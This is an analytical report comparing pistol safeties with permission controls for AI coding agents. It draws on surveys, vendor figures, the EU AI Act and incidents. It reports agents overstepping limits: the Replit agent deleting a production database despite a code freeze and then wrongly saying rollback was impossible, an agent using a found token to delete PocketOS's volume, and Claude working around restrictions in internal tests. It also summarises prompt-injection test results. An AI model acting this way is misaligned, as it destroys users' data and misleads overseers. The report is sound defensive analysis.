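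In Yan's experiment on permission policies, the participants without software jobs behaved differently from Claude Code's users. When they could write standing rules for their assistant, they set most of them to "ask", as Salerno and colleagues note. But they had supervised it for only one simulated day, and Claude Code's newest users also mostly kept manual approval. Anthropic suggests that people may stop approving each action more slowly, or in a different way, in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, but a lawyer who stops checking an agent's contracts may not learn about a mistake until there is a dispute.

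## Backup protections used as the main protection

Prediction 3 was that operators who stop using permission prompts would rely on a weaker protection before going without any, as Ireland's father did with the half-cock notch.

A developer who no longer checks an agent's commands usually has several other protections. Most software projects keep a version history in a program such as Git, so the developer can restore any saved version. Claude Code also saves copies of the files it edits, called checkpoints, so a user can rewind a session. Companies keep backups of their data, and some developers use a sandbox. The model may also avoid a harmful action without anyone stopping it.

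| Protection | Built for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Saving and comparing versions of a project | Unsaved work, and files outside the project or that Git ignores |
| Claude Code checkpoints | Quick undo during a session | Changes made by shell commands and most edits by helper agents |
| Data backups | Hardware failures and disasters | Changes since the last backup, leaked secrets |
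| Sandbox | Limiting which files and networks a command can reach | Files and secrets inside it |
| The model's caution | Avoiding harmful actions in the first place | Instructions that the model ignores or loses during a long session |

Anthropic warns users that Claude Code's checkpoints don't replace version control. If a developer approves a deletion command without reading it because Claude Code can rewind, they are relying on a backup that doesn't cover that command.

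Makers sometimes encourage people to rely on backup protections. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex checks at launch whether a folder has a version history. If it does, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands there without asking, and otherwise it recommends read-only access. The sandbox stops the agent from changing Git's own records, but full access removes the sandbox.

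### Whether people fall back on a backup

82.2% of respondents told Salerno and colleagues that they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said they were more willing when safeguards limited risky actions. Both results fit the prediction. One interviewee relies on backups and Git to recover from an agent's mistakes. Another, asked about oversight, described crossing fingers and hoping that the agent does the right thing, an approach that leaves little protection except the model's caution.

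Granting more permissions in an isolated environment can be sensible, because there is less to lose. The survey doesn't show whether respondents had checked that their protection worked. Respondents didn't treat this protection as a reason to allow everything, since 69.2% were less likely to grant permission to delete files.

Wu and colleagues' survey found no significant link between autonomy and safeguards, which is less favorable to prediction 3. If people secured a second protection before loosening the first, more autonomy should go with more safeguards. But prediction 3 requires only that people keep a protection they already have, and nobody seems to have recorded the order in which developers give theirs up.

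It is also hard for a developer to end up with no protection. In Claude Code's bypass mode, deny rules still work, the model may still avoid harmful actions, and the project probably has a version history. Nearly everyone who turns off the prompts therefore relies on some other protection, even without having thought about it. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that people say they give agents more freedom when they believe something else will limit the damage.

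### How often people could undo the harm

Zhong and colleagues looked at recovery in the 207 of their 290 reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Of the cases where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% were easy to repair, for example with one Git command. Another 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. The remaining 40% were unrecoverable. Everything was lost in 23%, and part of the work was lost in 17%, often because the user hadn't yet saved it in Git.

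The 40% includes people who had no backup, so it doesn't measure how often backups fail. It probably also overstates how often harm is permanent, because someone who repairs the damage in a minute has little reason to report it. If people were ten times as likely to report permanent harm as harm they could repair, only about 6% of all cases would be permanent. The factor of ten is invented to show how much the figure depends on who reports.

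Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations in the study, and they may be undercounted because victims can't report leaks they never notice. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't make a leaked secret private again. Canceling a leaked password prevents further use but doesn't undo what the attacker has already done with it, and a leaked customer list can't be canceled at all.

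Version history also has gaps. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project, where Git normally keeps no record. Git also stores its history in an ordinary folder that an unrestricted agent can delete. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that, while rebuilding a test environment, followed links from there into the live files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. The incident also damaged the Git repository, leaving its history unrecoverable. Commenters on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote copy.

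### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes code from users' descriptions. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data.

SaaStr writes that the version of the app Lemkin's team was working on shared a single database with the live app, and that the agent had direct access to it. The team had assumed that their version had its own database. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a ban on changes, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

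When some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent's later explanation to Lemkin was that it had panicked (Fortune, 2025), but a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to his post, reproduced by LatestLY. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reports. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from an agent.

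The recovery tool worked, although Lemkin had been relying on the model to follow his instructions. His case only partly matches half-cock carry. He used a weak protection as his main one, but he hadn't given up a better control, because Replit didn't offer one for a freeze. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports of a model not following explicit instructions. In 28 of them, the harness had removed the instruction from the text available to the model when it shortened a long session.

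Within days, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* says the change started in beta and was due to reach all users within weeks. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. The company also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and promised a planning mode that changes nothing. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. The separate database matters most for this kind of accident because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

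### Relying on what the maker never promised

People who carried the pistol at half-cock had relied on the trigger not releasing the hammer from that position, but with the later "Series 80" hammers it does. According to Sight M1911, the half-cock notch was only ever meant as a fail-safe. The makers could therefore change it without going back on any commitment to people who used it as a safety.

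There doesn't seem to be a well-documented AI case in which a user relied on behavior the maker hadn't promised and lost protection when the maker changed it. A change to OpenAI's Codex is a partial parallel. Codex's Linux sandbox used to work in WSL1, an older system for running Linux programs on Windows. In version 0.115, OpenAI rebuilt the sandbox on a different component and ended support for WSL1. But WSL1 users had relied on a supported feature, and OpenAI documented the change.

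Two incidents at the cloud host Railway show how people can misjudge what a backup covers. In April 2026 an AI agent working for the startup PocketOS found an access token on a user's computer and used it to delete the storage volume holding the production database. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent had used the API, the interface for other programs, where deletion was immediate. Another customer lost a volume that month, and a Railway employee told them in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

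Railway recovered PocketOS's data from offsite backups that it keeps for hardware failures and natural disasters. It then extended its 48-hour window for undoing volume deletions to cover deletions made through the API (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026).

Another customer, docrocket-mad, later asked for the same rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after losing data to a command run inside the database. The accepted answer was that Railway couldn't help, because the volume was intact and the safeguard didn't cover such commands. The customer replied that the account of the PocketOS rescue had arguably "created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does".

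This isn't quite the missing AI case. The customer doesn't say that an agent ran the command or that the PocketOS story was why they had no backups, and Railway hadn't withdrawn anything. But one successful rescue could plausibly lead other customers to expect the same.

### When relying on a backup is sound

A good backup can make it reasonable to check less. In the earlier cost example, checking cost $16.67 a day and could prevent an average loss of $25 a day. If a backup repairs nine out of ten of those $5,000 accidents for $100 each, the average accident costs $590, or $2.95 a day. Even a developer who catches every dangerous command then spends more on checking than it saves.

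If the backup has stopped working without the developer noticing, the expected loss is still $25 a day. A developer who would otherwise have caught every dangerous command is then worse off than with no backup, because trusting the backup led them to stop checking.

People therefore need to test a backup by restoring something from it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how the Swedish version of *The Challenge* lost a finished season. The programme director blamed a failed backup system, and the team had to edit the season again from the raw footage. TV4, which commissioned the show, attributed the accident to "the human factor" and not to AI. It is unclear why the backup failed, but a trial restore might have exposed the problem.

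The backup also has to survive whatever defeats the main control. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, PocketOS complained that its backups sat on the same volume as its live data, so one request wiped both. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. On either account, PocketOS couldn't use those backups when it needed them, but the offsite copies survived.

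Even without AI, a backup can fail along with the system it protects. When Google Cloud deleted an Australian fund's infrastructure in 2024, Google's copies in another region didn't help, but a backup with a different company did (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, 2024). For a developer, a remote Git copy is safer than a local one, provided the agent can't overwrite it. A general allow rule for `git push`, which UpGuard found in about a fifth of settings files, could let an agent do that. The model's caution is the least independent backup, because the same model that misjudges a command has to recognise the danger.

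Finally, the backup must cover the harm in question. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything in that container, including Codex's own credentials. A developer can reasonably turn the prompts off if the container is disposable and holds only a copy of the project, with no secrets and no way to change the original. This is no longer reasonable if the container holds a password for the live database, because deleting the container won't undo what the agent did in the database.

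## Where a software permission differs from a pistol safety

Someone who uses the history of firearm safeties to predict what will happen with AI controls could wrongly expect a better design to end complaints about a control. They could also wrongly expect a bad control to last for decades, when its maker could replace it in a week.

### False alarms

The thumb safety on an M1911 blocks one act, the release of the hammer. It blocks wanted and accidental shots alike, so the user must judge when to disengage it. A permission system for an AI agent has to sort an open-ended range of actions. Salerno and colleagues point out that the agent chooses commands as it works, and that developers must judge both what a command will do and whether it fits the task they delegated.

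Anthropic gives an example based on its own incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project's history). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. A rule that always blocked this command would also stop users who did want to delete branches on the server.

A system that has to guess what the user wanted will make two kinds of mistake, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Anthropic's automated review has two stages: a quick filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

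| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, so the true figure for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for about a twentieth as many false alarms.

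Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistakes. Suppose again that one action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the two stages would block 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 400 safe ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes.

At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that automated review works without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since March, so the false alarm rate may now be lower, but the Gusto figure alone still can't show that automated review stopped anything dangerous.

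Pistol safeties are therefore too optimistic a guide to what better design can do for software permissions. Putting a safety lever on the other side of the frame solves the problem for left-handed shooters, and a transfer bar blocks almost no shot that the user intends. But a permission system will block some actions the user wants as long as the danger depends on what the user meant, so even a well-designed one leaves people some reason to bypass it.

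### A hundred decisions a day

Anthropic says developers have to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions every day when they work with permission prompts. A soldier might take his pistol's safety off in combat only a few times in the whole war, if at all.

Each delay is also more dangerous with a pistol. A slow draw could kill a soldier, so he had reason to resent the safety lever even if he might need to release it quickly only once. An approval prompt delays a developer by perhaps ten seconds, and the annoyance comes from repetition. Evidence from firearms therefore overstates how strongly people will object to a single interruption, and it is little help in predicting how interruptions add up. An agent that asked for approval once a week might meet much less resistance than the pistol's lever did.

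Frequent prompts also give people a lot of weak evidence that nothing will go wrong. A developer who approves 100 commands a day reaches a thousand in ten working days. If one command in 10,000 would cause serious damage, the chance of getting that far without an accident is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

Nine in ten developers would then get through a thousand approvals without an accident, even though each could expect one about every 100 working days. A soldier had far less experience of his own and relied more on what his instructors and friends told him. Developers may therefore become overconfident faster than the pistol stories suggest.

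Software can also save a developer's answers and use them to predict the next one, whereas the pistol's lever worked the same way however often a soldier had ignored it. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A system that based its predictions on a tired developer's answers would approve too much.

### Who holds the control

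The Army could tell a soldier how to carry his pistol and punish him for disobeying, but it couldn't keep the safety lever up while he was on patrol. A company that runs an AI service can enforce a control on its own servers, and an organisation can lock the settings on its employees' computers.

Developers can edit some of Claude Code's controls, such as the permission rules, which are in files on their own machines. During automated review, a separate check on Anthropic's servers also scans what the agent reads for hidden instructions. Developers can't edit this check, although they may lose it by switching to another mode.

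The firearm record overstates how often users will bypass a control that somebody else enforces. Whoever enforces the control can still remove it, however. The Shanghai police force had the safeties disabled, and individual officers had no say. An administrator can similarly loosen a setting for a thousand employees at once. The administrator doesn't have to answer the prompts but may hear many complaints about them. Whether the control stays in place then depends on how the administrator responds to that pressure, and the Shanghai force is the only firearm case that offers any evidence about this.

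Models that people run on their own machines are much closer to the pistol. Someone who downloads a model can choose or rewrite the harness around it, and no company can switch a missing check back on. Further training can also weaken the caution that the maker trained into the model. The pistol comparison understates how widely these changes can spread, because a gunsmith has to disable each safety separately, while one person can publish an altered model or harness for thousands of others to copy.

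### Counting bypasses and changing the default

Nobody counted the pistols that soldiers carried at half-cock, but Anthropic could count the sessions that started in bypass mode. The right-handed lever stayed on the standard American sidearm until 1985, 74 years after the Army adopted the pistol. Anthropic began making automated review the default only a week after announcing the change in August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

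The "Series 80" hammer affected only guns fitted with it, while a software update can change copies that people already use. But Anthropic let developers who had set their own default keep it, and others who had chosen a different mode might see one message asking whether they wanted to switch.

A software maker can also compare accidents under different controls. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

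The comparison is weaker than it looks. It covers only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those users chose their own modes. It also omits how often the safety system flagged each kind of session. If the system flagged sessions with automated review more than about 2.6 times as often as sessions without it, serious harm would be more common per session with automated review. Even with these limits, the comparison is better than any available for the M1911.

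The firearm record overstates how long a poorly fitting software control must stay in use, but it is little help in predicting what happens when one change reaches everyone at once. Soldiers who mishandled the half-cock notch made their mistakes separately, whereas a reviewing model may miss the same dangerous command for every user.

An update can also introduce new gaps. Anthropic strengthened automated review after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with invented examples. On a fresh set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% overall, but an update that raised it would have reached users just as fast.

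AI companies also have commercial reasons to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic reports that business users of automated review complete about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway. The company that counts the bypasses also decides which counts to publish, so outsiders can't easily check whether a new default made users safer or only increased their output.

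### An agent that tries another way

An agent blocked by a restriction sometimes looks for a way around it, which a pistol with its safety on does not do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in those found so far. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

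The firearm record understates the risk for AI systems, because in every case a person bypassed the safety. An AI agent can bypass a control itself, so an operator who has left every control switched on may still have one that isn't working. The cause can be similar, though, since a control that obstructs the work may lead both the user and the agent to look for a way around it. Anthropic attributes several earlier incidents to the model being "overeager", meaning that it did more than the user would have approved in order to finish a task.

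Strangers can also influence an agent by planting instructions in the text it reads. How much a bypass adds to this risk depends partly on the model. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested several models for Anthropic with 72 attacks of this kind, repeating each ten times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded under automated review and 19.03% under full access. With Anthropic's newest models at the time, none succeeded under automated review and an average of 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode.

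Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before the results came out, so the results are poor evidence about which product is safer now. But they suggest that the same shortcut can be much riskier with one model than with another, so a developer who has used bypass mode safely with one agent has learned little about how risky it is with a different one.

An agent's ability to try something else can also help the user. When automated review blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false alarm may therefore delay the developer only briefly, while a soldier whose pistol won't fire has to solve the problem himself. In this respect, developers have less reason to switch off a control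 than the pistol comparison suggests. However, the instruction not to work around the block depends on the model following it, and Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit failed because it was only an instruction.

### Who is harmed and who answers

A soldier who carried his pistol at half-cock endangered himself and the people near him, but carrying it that way might also save his life. An operator who skips permission prompts saves a few minutes, and any data lost as a result may belong to customers who had no say in the decision. Operators who bear little of the loss have less reason to check, so they probably bypass prompts more often than the firearm record would lead us to expect.

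The law can change this by making the operator or the maker pay for harm to others. How it divides the blame matters, because the maker can cite its warnings and the operator can blame the design.

Both arguments came up in *Sturm, Ruger & Co., Inc. v. Day* (1979), an Alaska Supreme Court case about a revolver. In 1972, Michael Day was unloading the gun in the cab of his pickup, with two young friends beside him. It slipped, he grabbed it, and it fired into his leg.

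Day wasn't bypassing a safety. The evidence was that he had the hammer on the loading notch, the correct position for unloading. He argued that he had accidentally pulled it off the notch, presumably by catching the trigger. The instruction booklet warned that a hard pull could do this and that the notches gave "only partial security". The manufacturer said Day should have read or remembered the instructions and was careless to unload the gun in a cramped cab.

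The court held that the warning didn't excuse the manufacturer, because a warning couldn't protect someone who dropped the gun by accident. There was also evidence that the company's top officials knew the notches could fail and had led to serious injuries, but were slow to adopt a redesign that cost $1.93 per gun. So a maker that knows about a problem doesn't necessarily fix it, even when the fix is cheap.

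The jury had awarded Day $137,750 in compensation and $2,895,000 in punitive damages, the latter equal to $1.93 for each of about 1.5 million revolvers. The Supreme Court of Alaska found the punitive damages excessive and cut them to $250,000, then raised them to $500,000 in *Sturm, Ruger & Co., Inc. v. Day* (1980). It left the amount of compensation alone but ordered a new trial on how much of the fault was Day's. If a jury had found him 20% at fault, for example, his compensation would have fallen to $110,200. Two justices thought there was no evidence that he had been careless.

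The court's reasoning about warnings fits some AI users better than others. A developer who approves a dangerous command by reflex is a little like Day, because a general warning in the manual doesn't help when attention lapses. A developer who deliberately turns on bypass mode after reading a warning has a weaker case. But the court also asked whether a product was safe when people used it in a "reasonably foreseeable manner", and a company that offers bypass mode and counts how many people use it can hardly say it didn't expect them to. This was one state's ruling about a gun injury, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat an agent that deleted a database.

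The European Union's AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt. Makers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they assess risks. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware that they may rely on them too much. Organisations that use such systems, which the Act calls deployers, must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a supervisor approves everything without reading it, the maker, the deployer or both may have failed in these duties.

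Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, and the dates now in force are:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in amended form since 27 July 2026 |
| Makers must guard against foreseeable misuse that produces sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
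| High-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main rules. Matching requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 under the Machinery Regulation, which already deals with guards that workers bypass.

High-risk AI systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only once their design changes significantly. A pistol that stayed nearly the same for decades could have kept such an exemption indefinitely. Software that changes every few weeks may lose it quickly, depending on what the authorities consider significant.

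The Act's high-risk duties will probably not cover most of the developers in the studies of coding agents. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and writing ordinary software is not one of them. The most relevant duty already in force for these developers is their employer's duty to support AI literacy, and its amended wording doesn't require any particular level of literacy.

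### Amazon's "user error"

A December 2025 interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows how hard it can be to assign blame. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* summarises a Financial Times report that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

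Amazon disputed this account, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also called the interruption brief and said it affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions.

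Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Briefly's summary of the news coverage. But the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. So Amazon may be right that someone set the permissions too broadly, and the Financial Times may also be right that the agent chose to delete the environment. Either narrower permissions or a better choice by the agent might have prevented the interruption.

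Amazon called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" in the December incident and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, according to the Financial Times text in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. An engineer with the same permissions could indeed have deleted the environment by hand, but broad permissions may be fairly safe with an engineer who knows what not to touch and much less safe with an agent that inherits them. A company that gives an agent a person's access should expect the agent to use it in ways the person wouldn't.

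"User error" is also an unusual label here, because Amazon made the agent, employed the engineers and controlled the access. Using it only shifts the blame from one part of Amazon to another. If an outside customer had made the same mistake with Kiro, the label could have shifted both the blame and the cost to that customer. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in distinguishing user error from product faults.

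The public evidence can't settle the dispute. AWS wrote an internal report but never published it, and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The coverage doesn't show that anyone widened the permissions to save time, so this may not have been a workaround. TechRadar also reports that Amazon has since added "numerous safeguards", which suggests that it saw problems beyond one engineer's mistake.

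### Whether to keep the comparison

The pistol comparison is useful mainly because users have similar motives for bypassing both kinds of control. Salerno and colleagues found that developers' scrutiny of an agent depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of an action. A left-handed soldier on night patrol similarly had to weigh whether he trusted the notch, how fast he might need the gun, and what would happen if he made a noise. Anthropic says permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely. Locking a setting stops users from bypassing it but doesn't remove their reason for wanting to. A designer who has no usage data yet can therefore use the pistol example to ask whose work a new control will obstruct and what those people will do instead.

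The best reason to drop the comparison is that motives don't determine how many people bypass a control, how long they keep doing it or who gets hurt. Predictions about those questions based on pistols are too optimistic in some respects and too pessimistic in others, and the firearm record doesn't show which errors are larger. Developers' behavior can now be measured directly, and drug alerts are a closer match for permission prompts. The comparison also leaves out the AI agent. A designer who relied only on the pistol comparison would try to stop operators from switching a control off, but might never check whether the agent could get past the control while it was on.

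## Control designs and how well they hold in use

Prediction 5 was that making a control easier to comply with would reduce bypassing more than warnings do. The best test would be to count how many people bypass a control before and after its maker redesigns it, and compare the change with the effect of a warning. No AI company seems to have published both counts. Anthropic released figures on bypass mode for June 2026, two months before it changed Claude Code's default, but doesn't seem to have released matching figures since.

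The available evidence is less direct, but it shows what users must still do with each design, what harm the design fails to prevent, and what new reason it gives people to bypass it.

| Design | What it still asks of the user | What it misses | New reason to bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review | Clear instructions, and an answer when it keeps blocking | Harmful actions that it thinks the user approved | It blocks some work the user wanted |
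| Changes held until the user accepts them | One review at the end | Leaked secrets, and damage outside the computer's files | The work doesn't take effect until the review |
| Rules written in advance | A choice for each kind of action, before any case has come up | Whatever the user approves under an "ask" rule | A firm rule also blocks useful actions |
| Better-fitting sandbox | Setup, and a decision when work has to go outside | Damage to anything inside it | It needs adjusting when the work changes |
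| Locked settings | Nothing from the user, but upkeep from an administrator | Work done with other tools | Users have no approved way to do blocked work |

Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of design and found none that gives a strong guarantee with little effort from the user. They ranked the designs by judgement rather than measurement. Part of their survey is now out of date, because as of April 2026 they found no product that uses a model to judge whether an action fits what the user wanted, and Claude Code and Codex now both do this.

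### Automated review

Automated review comes closest to a passive safety such as a revolver's transfer bar.

In Claude Code, both stages read the user's messages and the agent's actions so far. The quick filter outputs only a yes or no on whether to block the next action. The slower check reasons step by step about what the action would really do, whether it is on a list of forbidden kinds of action, whether an exception applies, and whether the user authorised it.

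In the March 2026 test by Anthropic, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overreaching ones.

The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic found that adding all this material made the reviewer worse at judging overreaching actions. A version that saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly requested.

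The user's own words have therefore largely replaced clicking "approve" as the way to give permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. A developer who tells the agent exactly which files it may delete should get better protection than one who asks it to tidy up.

Automated review also fits some jobs better than others. By default, it trusts only the agent's current code repository and treats the company's other systems as external until someone lists them as trusted. A developer who works in one repository may never notice this, but someone who moves data between internal services all day will probably be blocked more often.

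Codex reviews fewer actions because most of them stay inside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. The reduction in requests depends on the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues say the ratios vary with the work and the setup.

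When automated review wrongly blocks an action, the user has a reason to stop using the review altogether. According to OpenAI, Codex users can instead approve a recently refused action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action and ends by itself, and the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again. This is an official exception, like the extra operating mode on a factory machine.

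Users may also have avoided automated review because of its cost, since the second model uses extra computation. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for this review on Claude Code's individual and team plans.

The best sign that automated review reduces bypassing comes from OpenAI's own staff. Within a week of its release, automated review covered most of the company's use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text the model processed, and the share was growing. Some employees may have switched from full access, as prediction 5 implies, but others probably switched from manual approval, and OpenAI doesn't say how many came from each. Employees may also be unusually keen to try their own company's product.

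Automated review may reduce harm as well. Among the flagged sessions from May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those under automated review and 6.3% of those with manual approval, and Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their caution or their work. Anthropic had advised people not to replace careful review with automated review for high-stakes infrastructure. Developers who followed this advice kept manual approval for work where a mistake counts as serious, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. Long unattended tasks would have the opposite effect, because a session with more actions has more chances to go wrong. Randomly assigning new users to a mode would remove both problems.

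Anthropic doesn't treat automated review as enough on its own. Its launch notice, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, and the August announcement still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Changes that wait for the user

A user who gets a permission prompt has to predict what a command will do. YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for AI agents, lets the command run and shows what it did while the user can still undo it.

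Suppose an agent runs a script to format some code. YoloFS writes every change to a separate holding area and leaves the original files alone. The agent sees the project with the changes applied, so it can keep working. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the script has deleted the documentation, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. At the end, the user sees all remaining changes together and accepts or discards them; the agent can't accept its own changes.

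Undoing a command doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, so by default YoloFS asks the user before a command reads from the home directory outside the project. The user can turn the answer into a standing rule for a file or folder, which applies to every command. This avoids a problem with allow rules for commands. Zhong and colleagues found that when Codex wrapped a simple edit in a long script, its "don't ask again" option offered either a rule so broad that it allowed any such edit or one so specific that it would never apply again.

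Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a new folder for deployment and then deleted the original, and Claude Code treated the deletion as part of deployment. The original files were still safe because YoloFS was holding the changes for the user to review.

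Zhong and colleagues kept the projects small, between 10 and 41 lines of code, to make unexpected effects easier to spot. A missing file would be much harder to notice in a project with thousands. The three uncorrected tasks were the ones where the damage looked like part of the job, so a person would have to catch the least obvious damage in the final review. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether people do, because a program played the user.

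The same program handled the permission requests in 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, allowing every request and choosing "don't ask again" whenever it could. Claude Code averaged 0.9 interactions per task on its own and 0.4 with YoloFS, with almost the same success rate (98% and 99%). Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where interactions fell from 0.8 per task to none. For files elsewhere, they fell from 1.1 to 0.9. Codex also averaged 0.4 per task, because its sandbox lets it work freely inside the project.

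These figures exclude the final review. If that counts as one more interaction, YoloFS would require more interactions than Claude Code for a single short task, but fewer in a session with more than two such tasks. In a long session, YoloFS would save the user many decisions, but the final review would also be longer.

People may pay more attention to this kind of review than to prompts. Developers who often inspect line-by-line lists of changes made fewer careless approvals of risky actions, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the list gives them something concrete to check. Claude Code's users also reject plans far more often than single commands. But a developer who has just watched an agent finish two hours of work has a strong reason to accept everything.

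YoloFS doesn't change the original files until the user accepts the changes, so a program running outside it, such as a website preview, would presumably keep showing the old version. A developer who wants to see each change immediately would have to accept changes every few minutes, and would probably stop reading them.

YoloFS also protects only files. It couldn't have held back the deletion of PocketOS's database, because the agent sent that request to another company's server. If the access token the agent used was stored outside the project, YoloFS might have required permission before the agent could read it. So far YoloFS works only on Linux.

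### Rules written in advance

A design with fewer prompts can protect users less. In the August 2026 experiment with 113 people, Yan had 35 of them write rules before the simulated day. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on each action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

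Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until the assistant asked. When it did, participants usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

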